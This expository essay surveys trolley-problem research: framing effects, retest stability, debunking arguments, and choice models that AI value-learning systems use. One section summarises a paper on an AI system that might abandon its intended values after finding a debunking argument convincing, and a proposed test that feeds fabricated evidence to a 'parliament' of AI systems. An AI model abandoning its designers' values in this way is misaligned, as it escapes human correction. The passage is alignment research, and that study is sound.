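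The effect is probably much smaller than the 2014 experiments suggested. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations for dilemmas like Footbridge and no reliable effect for dilemmas like Switch. On the same scale, the change from 18% to 44% is about 0.7. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes another meta-analysis in which the effect was below the usual threshold for "small". People who learned both languages early may not show the effect at all, since *Meanness trumps language* found no difference between their answers in the two languages.

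It isn't obvious which language gives better evidence of someone's values, because an answer in the native language may include a reaction the person would disown on reflection, and one in a foreign language may leave out a norm the person accepts.

### Mood

In 2006, the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed people either a comedy sketch or a dull documentary before they answered. Those who had watched the comedy were more likely to approve of pushing the man, but no more likely to approve of turning the trolley. Fewer than 100 people took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In 2011, Nina Strohminger and colleagues found that the effect depends on the kind of good mood. Amusement made people more accepting of acts like pushing the man, while the uplifting feeling from inspiring stories made them less accepting.

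### Advice from a chatbot

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT was released, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Some of its replies gave arguments for the sacrifice and others gave arguments against it. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these replies before asking them about Switch or Footbridge.

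People tended to follow the advice in both cases, and in Footbridge the majority answer depended on which advice they had read. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor. Eighty percent of participants said they would have given the same answer without the advice. But the answers participants thought they would have given also depended on which advice they had read, so researchers can't remove the influence by asking people to discount it.

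These results come from the 767 people who correctly remembered what the advice was and who gave it. Leaving out the other 59% may have made the advice look more influential than it would be on people who skim it. The experiment also had no group without advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added one in Japan, where 50.5% of people who received no advice approved of turning the trolley and 22.5% approved of the push. Advice changed answers to Switch but had no significant effect on answers to Footbridge. With only about 100 people reading each piece of advice, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the order of the questions also changed judgments of Switch more easily than judgments of the push.

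### How many people change their answers?

Most of these experiments gave different versions to different people, so they don't show how many individuals would change their answers. In the second language experiment, 18% would push in their native language and 44% in a foreign one. The share of people who would answer differently could be anywhere from 26% to 62%. It is 26% if everyone who would push in their native language would also push in a foreign one, and 62% if nobody would push in both.

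In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both framings. They concluded that their results strengthened the evidence that moral judgments are unreliable.

Other philosophers find the evidence less worrying. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that most judgments in framing experiments stay the same whichever version people read, so framing effects do not show that moral intuitions in general are unreliable. This is a good reply to anyone who would discard all of the answers, but it is less reassuring for someone choosing one wording for a large survey, because even a small effect can change the majority view when opinion is closely divided. Awad and colleagues used a random order, which at least stopped one order from affecting every answer in the same direction.

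### The same questions a week later

People's answers also change when the question stays the same. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, asked 122 adults about a set of sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, so those who accepted more sacrifices than others the first time usually did so again.

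An average over several dilemmas can stay the same while the individual answers change. In a similar retest, 288 people, nearly all of them British, rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then rated them again about a week later. The correlation was again 0.66. About half the ratings changed, though only 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. A researcher who used a single dilemma to classify people as consequentialist or deontological would classify about one person in seven differently a week later. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

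Unstable answers limit how accurately any model can predict them. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a case 90% of the time, and their answers in different sittings are independent. If asked twice, they give the usual answer both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the unusual one both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so their two answers match 82% of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer is right 90% of the time, and no model can do better without information about what makes the person depart from it.

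We can also use the British retest to estimate how well any model could predict these answers. Ignoring answers at the midpoint, people stayed on the same side 86% of the time. If everyone were equally steady on every dilemma, they would give their usual answer about 92% of the time, and the best possible model would be right that often. If instead 72% of the answers never changed and the rest were coin tosses, agreement would also be 86%, but the best possible model would be right only 86% of the time. So a model that predicted 88% of these answers correctly might be close to the best possible, or it might be fitting chance patterns in the data.

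### Choosing who gets a kidney

The most detailed retests concern kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked fewer than 50 people, in ten separate sessions, which of two patients should get a kidney. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people and tested how well machine-learning models could predict their choices.

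Participants read eight facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Each participant did up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients in a new random order to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions. Those who kept coming back may have been more careful than the rest, so answers in the general population could be less stable.

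On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. By the formula above, someone with a 6% rate would give the same answer in two sittings 89% of the time, and someone with a 20% rate only 68% of the time. Answers were most stable in the easiest comparisons, where seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and changed more when the facts were more evenly balanced. People who took more facts into account were also less consistent.

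Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then classed 147 people as relatively stable in both their answers and their models, 153 as relatively unstable in both, and the rest as mixed, in two smaller groups. The stable people relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them, while the unstable people kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact.

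Models trained on one person's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but this model was less accurate than the individual models for every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable because random answers can't be predicted reliably. But in three of four tests, the individual models also made more errors for the unstable people as time passed after training. Random answers around fixed priorities would produce a steady error rate, so something else must have been changing, perhaps people's priorities or how carefully they read.

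### Consistent trade-offs

People can be inconsistent about individual cases and still have values that guide their answers. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, looked for such values with a dilemma about a war. One country is certain to win, and the more enemy civilians it bombs, the sooner the war ends and the fewer soldiers die. Bombing always saves more people than it kills, but the margin varies. The 1,745 participants answered 21 versions with different numbers, and most versions let them sacrifice some civilians to save some of the soldiers.

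The researchers checked whether one consistent ranking of outcomes could have produced all of a person's choices. It could not if, for example, one choice implied that outcome X was better than outcome Y and another implied that Y was at least as good as X. In each set of 21 versions, 71–78% of people never contradicted themselves. Simulated participants who responded to the numbers as people did on average, but had no consistent ranking, almost always contradicted themselves at least once. Half of the simulated participants who chose at random contradicted themselves at least 61 times.

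Consistency was easy for people who always spared every civilian or always minimised deaths. But most participants chose a compromise at least some of the time, and about 60% of those also never contradicted themselves.

Everyone answered the 21 versions again, with different facts about who had chosen to take part in the war. Guzmán and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to civilians' lives, with 0.5 meaning that civilians' and soldiers' lives counted equally. The weight was 0.61 when the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. The facts changed in ways that most people would consider relevant, so these differences are not framing effects.

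Guzmán and colleagues also argue that these compromises refute Greene's dual-process theory, which predicts that an emotional alarm will forbid killing any civilians. Greene replied that his theory allows compromises. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answer that the theory can't explain why the compromises are so consistent with one another. Whichever side is right, the consistency is good evidence that people were weighing lives against each other. But the experiment did not test whether they would weigh them the same way a week later.

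Helzer and colleagues found evidence of a different kind of consistency. They asked people for 32 judgments in eight contexts known to affect how acceptable a sacrifice seems. People largely kept their rank relative to one another, so those most willing to accept a sacrifice in one context tended to be the most willing in others. A context can change almost everyone's answers while the differences between people remain. This supports using the hypotheticals to judge whether Ann accepts sacrifices more readily than Ben, as long as both read the same version, but it doesn't show which version reflects what Ann herself thinks.

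### Noise or a change of mind?

Someone who gives a different answer a week later may have clicked carelessly or may have found a good reason to change their mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should ignore careless changes and follow well-reasoned ones, but that choices alone rarely show which kind has occurred. For example, some participants relied more and more on one fact about the patients. Their earlier answers are better evidence of their values if they were tired and looking for a shortcut, but their later answers are better evidence if they had worked out through practice what mattered most to them.

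If people change their answers for good reasons, most of the new answers should last. In the British retest, 241 people rated the six dilemmas a third time. The odds of changing a rating this time were about three times as high for people who had changed it between the first two sessions as for other people. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People's accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence, as the chatbot experiment showed, but together these findings suggest that most of the changes did not come from careful thought.

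People sometimes change their answers for a reason, as when participants in an experiment redirected real electric shocks to a different person the second time to spread the pain. Thomson gave opposite verdicts on Switch in 1985 and 2008, and a program that treated the difference as noise would average them and wrongly record her as undecided.

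## Should these intuitions count as moral evidence?

If someone gives the same answer to Footbridge every week, in any language and whatever case she considered beforehand, we know reliably what she thinks, but she may still be wrong about what is right. Philosophers who test principles against such judgments therefore need a reason to treat them as a guide to morality, and some critics think psychologists have found reasons not to.

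### Reflective equilibrium

Most defences of case intuitions rely on a method that the American philosopher John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in 1971. You start with the moral judgments you hold most confidently, leaving out any you made in anger, in haste or with something to gain. You then look for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, you give up whichever seems less credible, and you continue until they are all consistent. Thomson dropped an explanation about using people because it conflicted with her judgment about Loop, and in 2008 she gave up her verdict on Switch to keep a principle about killing.

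The method gives intuitions weight because moral arguments have to start somewhere. An argument for a moral conclusion needs a moral premise, and defending that premise requires another, until eventually the arguer has to say that something just seems true. Utilitarians do this when they say that suffering is bad whoever feels it. Defenders of case intuitions add that a judgment about one case can be as credible as a general claim. Kamm uses such judgments to choose between theories and to revise them.

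An obvious danger of reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method, is that people who share a prejudice will settle on principles that fit it. Singer, who had criticised the method in 1974, argued in 2005 that research on trolley cases shows that it is fundamentally misguided. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) mentions a reply by the philosopher Folke Tersman. In the wide version of the method, our moral views have to fit with everything else we believe, including what we learn about where our intuitions come from. If some intuitions turn out to be unreliable, we can give them less weight without abandoning the method. Greene even calls his own approach "double-wide reflective equilibrium", because it adds scientific knowledge about our own minds. He and Kamm disagree mainly about which judgments we should keep.

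### The debunking argument

Singer and Greene argued that the refusal to push the man is a leftover from our evolutionary past. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so our ancestors developed a quick emotional response to that kind of violence. Throwing a switch doesn't trigger that response. In 2005, Singer asked why it should matter morally that someone killed "in a way that was possible a million years ago" rather than in a more recent way, and answered that it doesn't. Greene made a similar argument in 2008.

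Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, restated the argument using his newer experiments on personal force. In outline:

1. People accept killing the man much less often when the agent uses personal force.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference in these cases.
3. People's judgments about these cases therefore respond to something morally irrelevant, so they are at least somewhat unreliable.
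4. Counting deaths can't be the source of the error, because the number of deaths is the same with and without personal force. The source must be the intuitive reaction against pushing.
5. We should therefore discount the refusal to push, but not the reasoning that favours saving more lives.

Strong evidence supports the first premise. In Greene's comparison of ways to get the man onto the track, 31% of participants accepted pushing him by hand, and 63% accepted opening the trapdoor with a distant switch. Few philosophers of any school would reject the second premise and say that using a pole is morally worse than using a lever. Most of the dispute is about how much follows from these premises.

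### Berker's objection and Greene's answer

Berker first rejects some quick arguments against these intuitions. An emotional judgment isn't necessarily wrong, because emotions may help people recognise what matters. We could call the emotion a crude shortcut only if we already knew the right answers and could check how often it misses them. If a judgment were suspect just because evolution shaped it, we would also have to distrust the tendency to add up benefits, along with mathematics and science.

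Berker thinks the argument about irrelevant factors is better, but that neuroscience contributes nothing to it. The second premise is a moral judgment, which no brain scan could support. Once we accept that premise, we can delete every mention of emotion without weakening the argument. He allows that brain research might provide hints, much as a friend might suggest that a mathematician try a particular theorem, but the finished proof would not depend on the friend's advice.

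Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise, but maintains that the science still contributes to his argument. He compares his argument to research showing that a defendant's race influences juries in death-penalty cases. That research can't show that race *ought* to be irrelevant, but it shows anyone who already thinks so that some verdicts are unfair, which they could not have learned by reflection alone. He also grants that his argument doesn't require neuroscience, since behavioural experiments can support its first premise. Both sides seem partly right, because the experiments matter to the argument but the brain scans are dispensable.

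Berker's other worries are harder to answer. One is that personal force may not be what people are reacting to. In another version of Kamm's turntable case, the agent pushes the five out of the trolley's path, and the turntable hits and kills a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, even though the agent's own muscles drive the turntable into him. Berker also asks whether people would object just as much to forcing the man off the footbridge at knifepoint, or tricking him into stepping backwards. If they would, they might be objecting to the agent's control over the man, which is much less obviously irrelevant. Greene replies that such cases don't refute the finding that personal force has an effect. That is true, but they do affect how much of the refusal we can discount, and about two in five people still said no even with the trapdoor.

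Berker also points out that deontologists can make the same accusation in reverse. They can say that counting deaths leaves out something relevant, such as the fact that a benefit to the five does nothing to compensate the man who dies. Greene answers that the two kinds of judgment work differently, since people who accept the sacrifice can say why, while people who refuse often can't. He and a colleague also found that people's moral judgments became more consequentialist after they worked on tricky math puzzles that taught them to distrust their first answer.

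This shows, at most, that consequentialists know which rule they are applying. A jury that convicted every defendant would also know its rule, and race would not affect its verdicts, but those verdicts would hardly be fair. Greene accepts that his argument leaves open the possibility that deontological thinking is generally right and our intuitions apply it imperfectly. He hopes scientists will eventually trace every departure from consequentialism to a factor we all consider irrelevant. He has argued that even the distinction between means and side effects comes from the way an automatic system in the brain represents actions. But many people who learn this will still think the distinction matters, so he can't rely on the kind of agreement that supports his premise about personal force.

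### Unfamiliar problems

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, tried a more general route to consequentialism. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are fast but inflexible, and a manual mode. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, sets out the steps, which are roughly these:

1. Deontological judgments depend mainly on automatic emotional responses, and consequentialist judgments depend mainly on conscious reasoning.
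2. Automatic responses are reliable only for problems on which trial and error has trained them, through our own experience, our culture's or our ancestors'.
3. Switch and Footbridge are unfamiliar problems, for which we lack that training.
4. In such cases we should therefore rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning, which favours consequentialism.

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, which is awkward to apply to Footbridge. Greene and Singer's evolutionary explanation was that people have been shoving each other for millions of years. If so, our reaction to a shove has been trained about as much as any moral reaction could be. Greene can reply that shoving someone to save five lives is still new. But almost any situation is new if we describe it in enough detail, so he needs a principled way to decide which details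 count. He suggests that a problem is probably unfamiliar if it comes from recent cultural change. He also suggests this is probably so if people disagree about the problem without disagreeing about the facts, though that test would make many of the oldest questions in ethics unfamiliar too.

The step to consequentialism is also doubtful. Someone can reason slowly and consciously from the premise that nobody may use another person without consent. Greene says that philosophers who do this are mostly rationalising a gut reaction. But conscious reasoning doesn't supply its own premises, so a utilitarian also has to start from something that seems true.

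Lott thinks the origin of a judgment has no bearing on whether it is justified. He discusses another of Greene's examples, in which adult siblings who grew up apart fall in love and take precautions against having children. Greene argues that an aversion that evolved to prevent genetic disease gives us no reason to condemn them. Lott replies that if there is a good reason to condemn them, the evolutionary explanation doesn't remove it, and if there is none, we should stop condemning them however the aversion arose. This is a good reply for someone who has a reason independent of the intuition. But a person whose only evidence is that pushing the man *seems* wrong needs to know what makes it seem so.

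Even Greene doesn't want people to distrust their intuitions all the time, since he thinks automatic responses handle everyday problems well. Freiman, in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, argues that this commits Greene to more than he admits, because some intuitions bring the benefits he expects only if people accept them as correct in their own lives, not just as useful habits.

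### Adding more options

The American philosopher Peter Unger questioned the refusal to sacrifice one person, using an argument that did not rely on brain science or evolution. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), he imagined a trolley heading for six people. In the simple version, the agent can do nothing or use a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into the trolley's path, killing him and saving the six. Most people reject sending the man. Unger then added two intermediate options, in which the agent can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill three people or crash a second trolley into it, killing the two people aboard the second trolley. Unger claimed that most people who consider all four options prefer to send the skater, which kills only one person.

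In Unger's explanation, people who see only two options think of the six as part of an emergency and the skater as outside it. Intermediate options that put several other groups at risk make this boundary seem arbitrary. On this view, the extra options remove a distortion, so people's answers to the longer case are better evidence. *Frances Kamm and the Metaphysics of Morality* uses the case to argue that a well-designed survey could challenge the reliability of a whole type of intuition.

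The experimental support is mixed. *When killing the heavy man seems right* reports no significant effect from adding options with Unger's original materials. With adapted materials, people were more likely to prefer pushing one person to doing nothing when certain other options were available. Judgments also carried over between cases with several options and cases with two, in both directions. Extra options can therefore change people's judgments, but the experiment doesn't show which version distorts them.

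Kamm replies that both judgments could be correct, because what an agent may do can depend on what else the agent could do. Suppose an agent may turn a trolley onto a man, which would kill him, but could instead push him in front of it. That would stop the trolley, and he would lose only a leg. Kamm thinks the push is permissible here, even if it would be wrong when the only alternative is to leave him unharmed. She calls this secondary permissibility. Similarly, if the agent may divert the trolley towards three people, it might be permissible to kill one person instead, because this does less harm.

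Secondary permissibility is easiest to accept when the same person would suffer either way, as in Kamm's example, where the man keeps his life. Unger's skater gains nothing, because he was never among the three on the side track. Anyone who defends both judgments has to explain why a threat to three strangers should weaken his protection. Still, Kamm's reply blocks the direct inference from the four-option case to the two-option one. To make that inference, Unger would need to show that the other options don't change what the skater can reasonably demand.

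### Certain outcomes and missing rights

Other critics object to the cases themselves. Lillehammer notes that in 2012 the legal scholar Barbara Fried complained about "the intellectual hegemony of the trolley problem". She objected that the cases fix the outcome of each option in advance, while most of the harm people do to each other comes from ordinary, useful activities that carry some risk. A city that keeps a busy road open might expect two of its 500,000 residents to die there each year, without knowing which two. If nobody may kill some people to benefit others, it is unclear how the city could justify keeping the road open. If the road is acceptable because each resident's risk is only 1 in 250,000, we need a principle about how much risk is too much, and the verdicts on Switch and Footbridge don't provide one.

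The Kant scholar Allen Wood objected in 2011 that trolley cases leave out the rights, entitlements and circumstances that people would consider in real life. Real railways have owners, safety rules and trained staff, and there are good reasons to keep passers-by away from the switches. Knowing little except how many people will die encourages us to decide by numbers, and Wood thought intuitions formed this way were a poor basis for moral theory. If he is right, the common approval of turning the trolley is as suspect as the refusal to push someone off the footbridge.

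Defenders reply that the cases are useful because they leave out detail. If the five in one story were trespassers and the five in another were employees, we couldn't tell whether a change in verdict came from their rights or from the push. Writers can also add rights back deliberately, as Thomson did with the mayor's promise to the convalescents, which presumably makes most readers less willing to turn the trolley.

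Isolating a factor in one case doesn't show how much it matters in others. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 1988 that assuming otherwise is a mistake, which he called the "additive fallacy." Moral factors may interact, so that one matters a great deal in some settings and hardly at all in others. Joshua Greene found such an interaction between personal force and intention in his experiments on people's judgments. A pair of trolley cases can therefore show that a factor sometimes matters, but not how much weight it should have on a real road or in a hospital.

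Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless answer the objection about risk by extending the theory. According to Lillehammer, they argue that exposing someone to a risk is itself a kind of harm that innocent people have a right against, though other considerations can override that right. They also hold that, other things being equal, direct harm is harder to justify than indirect harm, even when the harm is only probable. For example, one laboratory might test a vaccine on an unwilling person, with a 1% chance of killing him, while another's vaccine production releases fumes with the same chance of killing a neighbour. A probabilistic doctrine of double effect can treat the test as harder to justify, because it uses the person exposed to the risk. A principle from the trolley literature can therefore cover uncertain outcomes, but this one doesn't determine how many expected deaths the city should accept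 when it builds a road.

### Debunking and the values given to AI systems

If people's values include mistakes that evolution produced, a machine that learns those values may learn the mistakes too. Dale and Saad examine this problem in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024). They illustrate debunking with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has good grounds for it. Debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill because selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

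The consequences for AI depend on how many values a debunking argument challenges. If a global argument debunked all of them and left no way to correct them, designers could not reasonably guess which values to give a machine. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible. Local arguments, such as Greene's against deontological judgments or others against favouring our own species, would require designers to remove some values or give them less weight. That could apply even to a machine built simply to do what people want, because people may want it to take account of evidence about where their values came from.

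Even an unsound debunking argument could lead a capable system to abandon values that its designers wanted it to keep, if the system met the argument after training and found it convincing. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could prevent this by removing the relevant ideas from the training data, since the premises are scattered widely and the system could reconstruct them. Training the system on examples of good responses is also difficult, because experts disagree about which responses are good.

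They would rather a system change its values too little than too much, provided that humans can correct it later. One approach might be a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a test they propose, each member would receive fabricated evidence meant to discredit the belief that premature death is bad by tracing it to evolution. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The design would pass if at least one member voted no.

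This caution makes sense when waiting does little harm, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that it is less suitable for combat or driving. In Footbridge, five people die if the agent waits. A parliament that did nothing whenever its members disagreed would give the deontological response to almost every sacrificial dilemma, even if most of its members favoured the sacrifice.

### If only some intuitions are unreliable

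Discounting an intuition means treating it as weaker evidence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone rejects 90% of wrong killings and 30% of permissible ones. If a killing is initially as likely to be wrong as permissible, her rejection raises the probability that it is wrong to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Now suppose that when the killing involves a shove, she still rejects 90% of the wrong ones but also rejects 80% of the permissible ones. Her rejection then raises the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, so it is still evidence that the shove is wrong, but weak evidence. Nobody can measure the real percentages, because that would require an independent way to tell which killings are wrong.

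The objection to using people as a means can therefore survive Greene's argument, because it doesn't depend only on reactions to pushing. Foot's judge doesn't have to touch the innocent man he frames, yet Foot expected most of us to be appalled. Some of the people who rejected the trapdoor may also have objected to using the man's body. A consequentialist can try to debunk these judgments too, but will need evidence about a factor other than pushing.

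Principles that fit every popular verdict exactly are more vulnerable, because if some verdicts are mistaken, the principles have been fitted partly to mistakes. In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) acknowledges that critics have made a similar complaint about her work. They compare her to the Ptolemaic astronomers, who kept adding circles to their model of the heavens to match what they saw. Her distinctions could still be right, but defending them against this complaint depends heavily on her idea of substitution and subordination, which is meant to explain why they matter.

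Some researchers want to filter people's intuitions before giving them to a machine. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) propose collecting quick, confident moral judgments in controlled experiments, removing biased ones and asking people to justify the rest. Reasonable disagreements that remain would go to public debate. They also describe Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, a related proposal by Julian Savulescu and colleagues. Policymakers would screen public attitudes for prejudice, then look for policies that both those attitudes and the major ethical theories support. Either filter could remove an effect of personal force, because nearly everyone agrees that personal force is morally irrelevant. But people also object to using someone as a means, and anyone applying these filters would have to take a side in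 the dispute between consequentialists and deontologists before treating that objection as a bias.

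## How does a learning system turn answers into a model of values?

A learning system has to use the judgments researchers decide to trust to predict answers to cases that no respondent has seen. Most systems start from a table of features and answers, like the earlier one for Switch and Footbridge. A researcher chooses a formula that links the features to the answers and decides whether everyone shares one set of weights. A program then finds the weights that fit the answers best and can use them to predict the answer to a new case from its features alone.

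### The choice model

A choice model is a formula that gives the probability of each answer from weighted features of the options. The usual one has the form that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a dilemma in which the agent can act or do nothing, it is:

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

- P(act) is the probability that the respondent chooses to act.
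- S is the total score in favour of acting.
- n is the number of features in the description.
- dₖ is how much more of feature k there is if the agent acts than if the agent does nothing.
- wₖ is the weight of feature k, which is positive if the feature makes people more willing to act and negative if it makes them less willing.
- e is a constant, about 2.718.

The formula converts a score of 0 to a probability of 50%, a score of 1 to 73%, and a score of −1 to 27%. We can also calculate the score S from the probability P by taking the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), called the log-odds. Keswani and colleagues used the formula for their kidney comparisons, with the eight facts about each patient as features and separate weights for each participant.

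A program fits the weights by searching for values that make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose a respondent says yes to Switch and no to Footbridge. Weights that predict a yes with probability 0.81 in Switch and 0.51 in Footbridge give her two answers a joint probability of 0.81 × 0.49, or about 0.40. Weights that predict 0.90 and 0.30 fit better, because 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. But if her two answers were the only data, the search would never finish, because larger weights would always bring the product closer to 1. The predictions would approach complete certainty based on only two answers. Fitting therefore requires either many more answers or an assumption about which weights are plausible.

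### Fitting Switch, Loop and Footbridge

The averages that Awad and colleagues found across 42 countries are enough for a small example.

| Case | Chose the sacrifice | Log-odds | One person's body stops the trolley | Agent pushes someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | 72% | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| Footbridge | 51% | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

Switch has neither of the two features in the last columns, so its score of 1.45 is the starting point. Loop adds the use of the person's body, and the score falls by 0.51. Footbridge also adds the push, and the score falls by another 0.90. The fitted model is therefore:

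S = 1.45 − 0.51 × (body used) − 0.90 × (push)

Using the person's body cuts the odds of a yes by about 40%, and pushing cuts the remaining odds by about 60%.

The model reproduces all three percentages, but this is no evidence that it is right, because three adjustable numbers can fit any three percentages. The column labels are also a choice. The 0.90 covers every difference between Loop and Footbridge, and Greene's trapdoor experiment suggests that the push accounts for only part of it. The formula also simply adds the two penalties, although Greene found signs that force and intention have a special effect in combination. Adding a column for the combination would not help with these three cases, because none includes a push without the use of someone's body, so the new column would be identical to the one for the push.

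A bigger problem is that the model has no weight for a life. In every case, acting saves five people and kills one, so the starting score of 1.45 combines the value of a net four lives saved with any general preference for or against intervening. If b is the weight per life and a is the weight on intervening, we can infer from the data only that 4b + a = 1.45. Many values of a and b satisfy this equation, and they lead to different predictions for a new case in which throwing the switch kills one person to save two.

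| Weight per life (b) | Weight on intervening (a) | Switch, five against one | Switch, two against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.36 | 0 | 81% | 59% |
| 1 | −2.55 | 81% | 18% |

In the first row, people don't care about numbers at all, while in the last they care a great deal but strongly dislike intervening. Varying the number of people on the tracks would help tell these possibilities apart, but another million answers to the same three cases would not. Such variation is one advantage of experiments like Guzmán's, which used 21 combinations of soldiers and civilians.

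The model also overestimates approval in Transplant. The surgeon uses the young man's body, so the model predicts 72% approval, as in Loop. If we count cutting him open as a push, the prediction falls to 51%, but only 17% of respondents approved in Gleichgerrcht and Young's survey.

Part of this error comes from comparing different groups of people, since only 62% of Gleichgerrcht and Young's volunteers approved of turning the trolley in Switch. We can correct for that by lowering the starting score from 1.45 to 0.49 to match. The two predictions for Transplant then fall to 50% and 28%, still well above 17%. The corrected model also predicts 28% for Footbridge, where the volunteers' actual figure was 16%. So the volunteers probably differed from the website's visitors in how much they minded the features, as well as in their general willingness to act. The model may also lack a feature that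 matters in Transplant, such as a doctor's duty to a patient. We can't tell from approval rates alone how much of the error comes from each.

### Learning principles from a few choices

An average can also hide differences between people within one group. If 81% of answers are in favor of turning the trolley, each person might say yes 81% of the time, or 81% of people might always say yes and the rest always say no. The formula gives the same weights either way. To predict a particular person's answers, a system needs that person's weights, which are hard to estimate because most people answer only a few questions.

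In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) ask how children solve this problem. Children see a small number of moral decisions, mostly by relatives, yet learn to judge situations and people they have never encountered. The researchers propose that children learn how much weight others give to a few general principles, rather than how much others value each individual.

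In this model, a person's moral theory is a set of weights on six relationships: oneself, relatives, members of one's own group, people one exchanges favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and everyone. The value of someone's welfare is the sum of the weights that apply to them. Suppose Ann gives a weight of 0.4 to relatives, 0.2 to her group and 0.1 to everyone. Her brother, who belongs to her group, counts for 0.7, and a stranger from another group counts for 0.1. She would tend to save her brother over five such strangers, who total 0.5, but would tend to save eight, who total 0.8, over her brother. Someone who had worked out these weights could predict how Ann would treat a cousin they had never heard of.

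The learner estimates the weights with Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible each possible set of weights seemed beforehand with how well it explains the observed choices. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so one member's choices give some information about the others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, with 500 to 2,000 observed decisions, most of them by the learner's own relatives and group. The learner soon estimated those agents' weights accurately but remained quite uncertain about the other group's.

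This test used no human answers to trolley cases, and the model as it stands could not explain them. The model scores an action only by whose welfare the action affects and by how much. Switch and Footbridge each set one stranger's life against five, so they would get the same score. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left rules of the form "do not do X" to later work.

### Borrowing information from the group

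*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* applied the same approach to real answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. Richard Kim and his co-authors, who included Kleiman-Weiner and Tenenbaum, first replaced the site's characters with more general features. A female doctor, for instance, counts once as female and once as a doctor, so an answer about her also provides information about other women and other doctors. This change reduced the number of columns from 24 to 18.

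They then used a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which each person's weights come from a bell curve centred on the group average. The program estimates the group's average and each individual's weights together. The fewer answers a person gives, the more the model pulls their estimate toward the group average, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the group's average weight on pushing is −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate from one man's few answers alone is −2.5, with a standard error of 1. The best estimate for him is an average of the two numbers, each weighted by one over its variance: (4 × −0.9 + 1 × −2.5) / 5, or about −1.2. If many more answers reduced the standard error to 0.25, his estimate would move to about −2.2.

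The model also learns which weights tend to go together. Someone who gives high priority to infants probably gives high priority to pregnant women too, so an answer about one group can improve the estimate for the other.

Kim and his co-authors trained the hierarchical model on the first eight answers from each of up to 128 respondents and tested it on each person's next five. Its accuracy kept improving as they added respondents. A version that fitted each person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to learn about anyone else. The hierarchical model was also more accurate than two versions that gave everyone the same weights, because it allowed for individual differences.

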